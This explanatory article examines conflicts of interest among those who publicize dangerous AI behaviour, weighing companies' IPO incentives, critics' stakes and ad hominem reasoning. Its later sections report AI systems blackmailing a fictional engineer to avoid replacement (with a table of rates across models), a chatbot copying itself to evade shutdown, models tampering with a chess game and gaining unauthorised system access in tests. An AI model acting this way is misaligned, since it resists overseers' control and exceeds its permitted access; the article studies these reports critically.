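# Conflicts of interest among people who publicize dangerous AI behaviour

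## Who reports dangerous AI behaviour, and why their motives are questioned

People and organisations that warn the public about dangerous behaviour by artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually stand to gain or lose money, reputation or support for a cause, depending on whether the public believes them. AI companies publish accounts of their own products' misbehaviour while they look for investors. Their competitors, businesses that test AI systems for a fee, non-profit groups and employees also publish such accounts. Readers of an alarming report, meaning a public claim that an AI system did or could do something dangerous, therefore have to judge both whether it is true and how far the interests of the person or organisation making it (the reporter) should count against it.

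An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. In a safety evaluation, testers give a model tasks designed to show whether it can or will do something harmful, such as deceiving its operator or helping with a weapon. Companies commonly publish a system card with a new model, a long document describing the model, the evaluations they ran and the results. An incident is an event in which an AI system does damage, or nearly does, outside a test. One example is the break-in by rogue agents at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Ma (2026) counts it among a string of alarming cases in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

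### The reporters

AI companies report on themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of how people had misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The misuse included cyber operations, influence campaigns, weapons research and large-scale fraud, according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*.

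AI companies also report on each other's models. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, was about the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding information useful for biological weapons.

A testing firm makes money by testing AI models or selling protection against them. HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI systems, announced in April 2025 that a single technique got past the safeguards of models from all the major companies. A safety organisation is a non-profit or public body that studies the dangers of AI or campaigns about them. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in February 2025 that some models had tried to tamper with a chess game when they were losing to a strong chess program.

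Current and former employees of AI companies also report dangerous behaviour. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research into making models do what people intend, at Anthropic. After another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned, Hubinger wrote on X that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill all humans. Randall puts his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade.

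### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, set it out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick 2003) quotes his description of it as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the person wants that could distort that judgement.

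Money is the typical source of a conflict of interest, but Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, also lists professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and family. He explains that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and he does not think it is more corrupting than the other interests. There is nothing wrong with wanting these things, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

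Applying the definition to AI takes some care. A doctor's profession determines the primary interest, but an AI company also has owners who expect a return, and a campaigning organisation has a cause, so accuracy is not the only purpose of either. The primary interest therefore has to come from the act of reporting. Anyone who tells the public that a system is dangerous is asking people to rely on that claim as information, so the primary interest is the claim's accuracy. The share price, consulting contract, donation and reputation are secondary interests.

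Thompson insists that a conflict of interest is a set of circumstances, not an event, and exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. A company that publishes an alarming report while preparing to sell shares has a conflict even if the report is accurate, and pointing out the conflict doesn't accuse anyone of lying. If money did distort the report, that would be a different and worse offence, for which Thompson uses words such as negligence, scientific misconduct and dishonesty. For the same reason, he objects to distinguishing "apparent" conflicts from "actual" ones, because the distinction suggests that no conflict exists until someone proves a bad motive.

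Thompson's argument gives readers a reason to consider a reporter's finances, though the reporter might well object that only the findings matter. Many of the people affected by a professional decision cannot judge whether it is sound, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Motives are no easier to inspect, because there are usually several, outsiders cannot see them, and the decision-makers themselves do not always know which one moved them. Both points apply with some force to AI, where the company that makes an alarming report is often the only one that has the model and the records of what it did.

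Thompson judges the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the size of the gain, the length and closeness of the relationship behind it, and the person's latitude in making the judgement. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anybody independent reviews the work. By these measures, an executive who stands to gain from a large share sale and chooses which test results to publish has a severe conflict, while an engineer at the same company who runs one of the tests to a fixed procedure has a milder one.

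### The dispute of autumn 2026

By June 2026, newspapers were reporting suspicion of the AI companies' motives. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within a fortnight both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown in the most advanced AI development, released new flagship models, and filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. That same month, an expert at Trinity College Dublin dismissed a warning from Anthropic as a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*).

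On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the proposal. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Randall reports preliminary talks about raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, roughly double its $965 billion valuation earlier in the year. He adds that in the 11 months through August Anthropic had committed to $517 billion of computing capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to go slower.

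In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press (AP) said on 27 September that the companies stood to gain political influence before the US midterm elections and money from their coming listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules while no regulation bound them. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

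The listings are weaker evidence of a financial motive than they seem, at least for OpenAI. Altman had told *Fortune* two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because "given everything happening with safety" it was the wrong time. A company that talks up danger to sell shares does not normally postpone the sale. But OpenAI may also have had financial reasons to wait. As Ma notes, the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards waiting, after shares in Musk's SpaceX rose on their debut and then fell sharply, and markets were still volatile in September. The postponement is consistent with both sincere worry about safety and ordinary financial caution, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motivated it.

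Evidence from the stock market is also mixed. AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay, so the warning was hardly just an advertisement for the industry. But Gil Luria, an equity analyst, doubted that investors would necessarily hold the calls for a slowdown against the companies, since neither was offering to cancel its listing for good, stop buying computing power or stop training models.

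Anthropic's share prospectus, which became public in October, contained the same kind of warning in legal form. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a word count of the risk sections in several technology companies' filings, with about 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. The length is poor evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers include every risk they can think of.

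People who play down the danger also have interests at stake. President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. ABC News reports that his deals with Silicon Valley firms tie the economy more closely to their success. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

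### Rejecting a claim because of who makes it

An alarming report shouldn't be rejected just because its maker profits from it. Logic textbooks call that kind of rejection a circumstantial *ad hominem* (Latin for "against the person"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines it as alleging that self-interest, and not good evidence, supports the arguer's position. Its example is a set of studies in which industrialists find that pollution at their own factories is within the law. The studies are self-serving but may still be sound.

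Philosophers of argument accept that a critic may point out an arguer's interests. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss Wilma, who argues that reports on acid rain exaggerate the problem. Bob replies that she sits on the board of a coal company and that nobody should take her argument at face value. Krabbe and Walton judge his reply reasonable, particularly if Wilma had not disclosed her directorship, but consider it a fallacy if he treats it as ending the discussion.

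Krabbe and Walton distinguish two charges that textbooks tend to conflate, both of which were made against Amodei in autumn 2026. The claim that his warnings suit a company in need of capital is a charge of bias. The claim that he calls for a slowdown while buying half a trillion dollars of computing capacity is a charge of inconsistency between his words and his conduct. Krabbe and Walton would reserve the term "circumstantial" for the charge of inconsistency, though they accept that it is commonly used for both.

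The two charges together can trap a speaker. If Wilma, who works in coal, denies that acid rain is serious, critics can call her biased, and if she says it is serious, they can call her a hypocrite. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out at a summer school in 1991. The head of an AI company faces the same dilemma or a slightly worse one, because critics who think that fear sells AI products can accuse him of bias whether he warns of danger or plays it down. If every possible statement counts against the speaker, the criticism no longer helps anyone tell a true statement from a false one. Krabbe and Walton suggest treating the attack as shifting a burden of proof that the speaker can still meet, for instance by pointing to an independent agency's investigation. In a discussion meant to settle a disagreement on its merits, they rule out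 "poisoning the well", the claim that nothing a certain person says could ever deserve a hearing. Sacks's phrase comes close to that, but the Dublin criticism does not, since the Irish experts also questioned the evidence behind Anthropic's warning.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, turns the distinction into two questions that a reader can ask about any such attack. The first is whether the critic concludes that the claim is false, or only that the speaker's word deserves less weight within the total body of evidence. Only the weaker conclusion follows. The second is whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility. Walton's example is a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child may fairly doubt her sincerity, but if she produces evidence of lungs diseased by smoking, her own habit has no bearing on that evidence. When a case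 rests entirely on a witness's word, as often happens in court, lawyers may legitimately attack the witness's credibility. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is close to pure testimony because it rests on his judgement, so his position at Anthropic matters a good deal to how a reader takes it. His position would matter much less to a claim about a break-in that the owners of the affected website could confirm from their own records.

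Other philosophers are, if anything, more lenient towards personal attacks. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, holds that raising a doubt about an opponent's good faith is not a logical mistake if the doubt is provisional, and David Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that the fallacy exists. But Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who has decided to set a company's motives aside may therefore keep discounting its report without noticing.

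### Accepting a claim because insiders know best

The opposite response is to believe the companies because they built the systems and have seen what they do. Philosophers call this an argument from position to know. It has obvious merit because Anthropic, for example, can examine how people use Claude, and outsiders mostly cannot. But Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, argues that any uncertainty in the testimony should carry over to the person who relies on it.

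Even honest insiders choose what to disclose. Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers activity that Anthropic disrupted. It cannot include misuse that the company missed, and readers cannot work out from it how much there was. Every case in such a report could be accurate, and the report could still make misuse seem more or less common than it is.

The choice of subject matters as much as the choice of cases. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told AP that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers, such as military AI systems that kill people. In the same story, ABC News lists surveillance, uncontrolled hacking incidents and the environmental cost of data centres among subjects the companies find less comfortable. Shoker's own field is security, so she too has a professional stake in which dangers get attention. That is a reason to check her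 point, which is easy enough to do by comparing what the companies publish on each subject.

Outside testers can narrow the gap only as far as they have access. The US government evaluates some companies' models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which President Joe Biden's administration set up in 2023 to work with companies that volunteered. Amodei promised in September to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic. That would let outsiders see what the company leaves out, provided that the evaluators are free to publish it.

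A report from someone with a stake in the matter deserves some belief, but usually less than the same report from someone with nothing at stake. To judge how much less, a reader can first list what the reporter stands to gain and lose, including what they would have gained by staying silent. The reader can next separate what somebody observed from what the reporter concluded, then estimate how much more probable the report would be if its claim were true than if it were false, and lower that figure to allow for the reporter's interest. Scientific journals, drug-safety agencies and security researchers have dealt with such reporters for decades, and their rules and failures show which precautions help. The reader can then check how well earlier alarming reports from AI companies, their rivals, testing firms, safety organisations and employees have held up.

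## Listing what a reporter stands to gain and to lose

A fair account of a reporter's interests includes what they stand to lose as well as gain, though people who question an alarming report usually mention only the gains. It compares publishing with what the reporter would otherwise have done, which is usually to say nothing or to publish something milder. A company loses little by disclosing an incident that the law requires it to disclose or that a journalist is about to reveal, but it loses much more by publishing one it could have kept quiet for good.

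For each gain or loss, the reader needs a rough idea of how large and how likely it is, and who in the organisation it affects. For instance, researchers who publish a striking result get the credit, but the sales staff lose the customers.

| Who is speaking | What they may gain if people believe them | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI company, on its own model | Investors impressed by the model's power, recruits, influence over new rules | Customers, lawsuits, stricter rules, political retaliation |
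| AI company, on a rival's model | The rival's customers | Trust in its own similar models, and a hostile report from the rival in return |
| Testing firm | Clients and publicity | Access to models, and contracts with the companies it criticises |
| Safety organisation | Donations, grants, influence over policy | Access to models, and credibility if the danger never appears |
| Employee | Public standing, a clear conscience | Salary, shares, future jobs in the industry |
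| Person who plays the danger down | Investment, sales, lighter rules | Reputation, and possibly liability, if harm follows |

Journalists who pass these reports on also have an interest, since frightening stories attract readers. Some entries could be listed as either a gain or a loss. For example, stricter rules cost an AI company money but may cost its smaller rivals more, so whether the company benefits depends on the case.

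### An AI company about to sell shares

Anthropic is a well-documented case. *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) reports that in mid-September, after Coxon's resignation had put AI safety in the headlines, several sources still expected the company to go public in 2026.

One alarming report in the prospectus is a useful test case. Mills notes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations and, in one case, reached an individual's personal information.

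Anthropic could gain from that disclosure in several ways. Investors may take it as proof of a powerful product, and warning them about a risk gives the company some protection if they later sue over it. A reputation for candour helps with hiring, and *The State of AI* notes that Coxon had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. The company may also benefit politically, because Democrats, whose leaders have backed calls for an AI bill, take control of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 30 November setting out five principles for AI legislation. In the same essay, he wrote that AI systems could be the "best tools for defending against AI that’s built carelessly or used maliciously". A warning that recommends the company's kind of product as the remedy hurts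 sales less than a warning alone.

The losses are at least as concrete as the gains. In February 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. It also told them that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

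How much a reporter stands to lose also depends on whether the report is about current or future models. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction above 10%, but stressed that current models posed little risk and that his concern was future systems. A warning like that lets customers buy today's model without much worry while investors imagine a far more powerful one. The break-ins involved models that Anthropic had already built, so it probably had more to lose by admitting them.

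Whether a company gains or loses from an alarming report can depend on a small difference in the chance of new restrictions, as an example with invented percentages shows. In September, Anthropic was discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion. Suppose a report makes its models look more capable and raises that value by 1%, or $20 billion, but also creates a 5% chance of restrictions that would cut it by 20%, or $400 billion. The expected loss is also $20 billion, so the company breaks even on average. A 4% chance of restrictions would give it an expected gain of $4 billion, and a 6% chance an expected loss of the same amount. Nobody outside the company can estimate that chance to within a percentage point, and the executives probably can't either.

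Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic also have to satisfy audiences that want different things, convincing Wall Street that their businesses are sound and governments that their models are not unacceptably risky. That September, Anthropic updated its models partly in response to complaints that they refused requests too readily, so some customers evidently found the models too cautious already.

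A company with a lot to gain and a lot to lose from a report still has a conflict of interest when it is unclear which is greater. It has reasons to adjust the report's wording, timing and emphasis, even if outsiders cannot tell whether the result is more or less alarming than the truth.

### Whether openness teaches rivals to say less

Staying silent also has benefits and drawbacks. Goldman (2025) considered them in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, after Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. The card described a test in which the model often resorted to blackmail. Headlines said the model "will scheme", and some people on social media said the results would make users distrust both Claude and Anthropic. Goldman worried that this reaction would lead other companies to disclose less.

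Her examples show that companies could already choose to disclose less. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model card only weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both decisions came before the headlines about Claude, so the backlash cannot have caused them. Michael Gerstenhaber, who leads a product team at Anthropic, had told Goldman before the launch that openness would instead put pressure on every company to be safer. OpenAI opened a public page of safety test results in the same month as the launch, though one page is weak evidence of a trend.

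A lack of alarming reports about a company's models may only show that the company discloses little about them. Publishing the system card hurt Anthropic in a way that its less open rivals avoided. That is some reason to trust the card, although a company that markets itself on safety may expect the card to help its reputation enough to make up for the harm.

### Fear as advertising

A common objection to alarming reports from AI companies is that the companies benefit from the fear. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) divides this objection into three claims: that talk of danger advertises the product's power, distracts from harms the companies are already causing, and wins regulation that shuts out competitors. Each claim involves a different audience and needs different evidence.

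Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes an early version of the claim that warnings about AI serve as advertising. The journalist Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers, because fearsome power was what it was selling. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling the public that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

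Others find this hard to believe. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman whose microwave cooks dinner perfectly but also paralyses the family and might kill them. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. These comparisons don't settle the question, because a truck's tendency to catch fire is no use to the driver, whereas in AI the dangerous ability is often also the useful one. A model that can find security flaws helps both the people who want to fix them and the people who want to exploit them.

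If fear were mainly a sales technique, AI companies should feature it most where they pay to reach customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The ads he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. Anthropic's prospectus, which addresses investors, is harder to interpret. Its warnings are extreme by Wall Street standards, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down a good deal to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Amodei has put his calls for a slowdown in essays about policy. This pattern fits an attempt to influence lawmakers, or sincere concern, better than it fits an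 advertising campaign.

Two other pieces of evidence weakly support the advertising claim. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies such as Anthropic warn of danger and then take in tens of billions of dollars. But a company that frequently does both will often do one soon after the other, even if the two are unconnected. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a frightening story about the model but left out the human prompts and interventions involved. The omission made the model seem more independent than it was, as the advertising claim predicts, but careless editing could also have caused it.

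### Fear as a distraction

Critics think that warnings of an apocalypse distract the public from damage AI companies are already doing, according to Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, an excerpt from a BBC article. Emily Bender, a linguist who spoke to the BBC, called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

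Anyone can check Khlaaf's complaint about Anthropic's choices against the company's policies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the broader claim, which is about the public, in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed about 10,800 people different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments did not measure how newspapers allocate space or how lawmakers spend their time. Attention is scarcer there, so the claim could still hold.

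Suspicion of the companies can be a distraction too. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in Jacobin a day after Seymour's article, Leigh Phillips argued to fellow left-wingers that people who dismiss the alarm as criti-hype are ignoring real dangers.

### Fear as a route to favourable rules

Regulatory capture happens when a law or a regulator comes to serve an industry instead of controlling it. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* describes AI safety rules as particularly vulnerable to it. Fixed costs are one way it can happen. If every AI company had to spend $50 million a year on testing, a start-up with annual sales of $100 million would spend half its revenue on it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and at that rate it would spend less than 0.1%. A law can avoid this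 by exempting small companies, but a large company that helps to write the law has little reason to ask for the exemption.

In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, instead expects frightened lawmakers to pass laws that free AI companies from oversight. Anthropic would ask for heavy rules if Sacks is right and light ones if Bode is.

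On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

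In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm to the developer. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry", and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

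Cheap audits would do little to keep small competitors out, so the draft counts against Sacks's version and fits Bode's better. Hashim's own explanation is that the Trump administration had targeted Anthropic and the company wanted to protect itself. If so, Anthropic has a reason to be careful with alarming reports, because a frightened public may demand stricter rules than the company wants. The critics also have a stake, since many campaign for tougher laws, but the text was public and readers could check their objections against it.

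Anthropic has disputed this reading. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated existing proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In December Amodei said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports. He also conceded that the clause on state laws was too broad, and promised to support mandatory audits and federal rules that mainly set a minimum, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). Those promises came after the outcry, so they are weaker evidence of the company's original intentions than the draft is. The bills Anthropic supports in 2027 will be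 better evidence.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander argues that all three claims are false. He first cites experts who don't work for the companies. A 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, found that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It also found that 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. Alexander then cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and began warning the public in 2023. He describes neither as affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he quit that year.

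The survey shows that some people with no shares to sell also believe in the danger. But academics who study AI also benefit when their field seems important, and researchers worried about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Its questions were also about AI in general, so the results cannot support any particular report about what a model did.

Alexander's other main point is that the companies' leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. Amodei took part in a discussion of the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. A 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026.

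Amodei already believed in the danger in 2013, which is strong evidence that he did not invent it to sell shares, but much weaker evidence that a given report from his company is accurate. His belief in 2013 could not have been based on anything Claude did in 2026, and someone who has expected a danger for thirteen years may be quick to see it in an ambiguous result. Early sincerity also does not explain why a company publishes one finding and not another, or why it publishes in the month before a share sale.

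Alexander's history doesn't answer the more careful critics either. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Even if everyone is sincere, investors may give the most money to the people whose views make the technology sound most important.

Alexander has interests of his own. He helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity, and one of his co-authors was Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees he cites as evidence. These interests don't affect the survey figures or the date of Amodei's discussion, which readers can check.

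### Interests other than money

Alexander's stake in his argument is mostly reputation and conviction. People who have defended a theory for years want it to be right, and they may have built careers and friendships around it. If a researcher's standing depends on having predicted deceptive AI, the researcher gains when a test seems to find it, even if the finding brings in no money.

People can similarly distort information to serve ends they see as righteous, a bias that Mark Cope and David Allison named in *White Hat Bias* (2010). They found that most of the later papers they examined made the evidence from two studies of sugary drinks and weight sound stronger than it was. The researchers citing the studies presumably wanted to reduce obesity. Cope and Allison declared funding from food and drink companies, which had an obvious reason to welcome their conclusion, but anyone could check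 it by comparing the later papers with the two studies.

White hat bias can affect an alarming report when a researcher leaves out a reassuring detail because they think lawmakers need to take the danger seriously. It can also lead a researcher to hold back a frightening result to avoid causing panic. Readers can look for this bias in the reporter's past statements, especially any about what result would change their mind. A reporter who has publicly named such a result will find it harder to explain away later.

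### People who play the danger down

Reassuring claims about AI need the same scrutiny as alarming ones. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he is not worried, but Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks's venture capital firm invests in technology companies, so lighter regulation could increase the value of what it owns. Andrew Ng argues in *The Psychology of AI Doom* that there are incentives for doomsaying. His point is fair, but he has incentives too. He invests in AI start-ups, and the article appeared in The Batch, a newsletter from a company he founded to teach people about AI.

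Investors in AI benefit quickly if people believe their reassurances, through higher share prices and fewer restrictions. Those reassurances can hurt them only later, if something goes badly wrong, and by then they may have sold their shares. People who warn of distant catastrophe have a comparable advantage, because they can keep moving the date and seldom have to admit a mistake.

Critics who accuse the companies of exaggeration have non-financial interests too. Bender co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025), a book arguing that the industry oversells its products, so solid evidence of a dangerous new ability would be awkward for her. Executives can have an interest in both warning about the risks and reassuring people about them. In his November essay Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which helps a company that wants to be trusted with the technology.

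Having an interest in reassuring people does not make someone's argument wrong either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, and began by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text for an opponent to answer. Readers can check that complaint against the community's writings without deciding what to think of Mechanize.

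## Separating what was observed from what was concluded

An alarming report usually combines four claims. It describes what an AI system did (the behaviour) and under what circumstances (the conditions). It treats the behaviour as evidence of the system's aims or abilities (the interpretation) and predicts what will follow (the forecast). A reader who separates these claims can accept that the behaviour occurred and still doubt the rest.

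In July 2025 Hinton told a London audience about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers meant to replace it. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine compared his account with the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, and found that a human had told the chatbot to care about its goal. Hinton left out this instruction, which changes the interpretation of the chatbot's behaviour.

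### Where an interest has most influence

A reporter's interest usually distorts the interpretation and the forecast more than the description of the behaviour. A test leaves a transcript, and inventing one would be fraud that a rival could expose by running the test again. But a reporter can describe the same transcript by writing that the model "sent a threatening email" or that it "schemed to survive", and no similar check limits that choice. Nobody can check a forecast about the next decade until the decade is over. By Thompson's measures, a conflict is more severe where the reporter has more latitude, and reporters have the most latitude in interpretation and forecasting.

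Testers who want a dramatic result can adjust a scenario until one appears, and testers who want to reassure people can set easy tasks. Companies that pay for medical studies can similarly favour designs that suit their products. Even an account of the observed behaviour can be distorted if the reporter describes one run and keeps the others private.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a scenario in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair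 in 84% of trials.

Anthropic said in the same passage that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic found worrying behaviour in several areas but did not believe it added up to "a major new risk".

The following month, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended the test to 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an agent that monitored a fictional firm's email and was instructed to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that Kyle, a new executive, was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had different goals. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. They then tested a version with the threat of replacement but no conflict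 over goals, and a control version with neither.

| Model | Blackmail with goal conflict and threat | Blackmail with threat alone | Blackmail with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

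A single rate for each model would hide most of the variation between test conditions. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed the conflict over goals, while Claude Opus 4's hardly changed. Llama 4 Maverick's rate reached 12% after a small addition to the prompt. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers added instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage.

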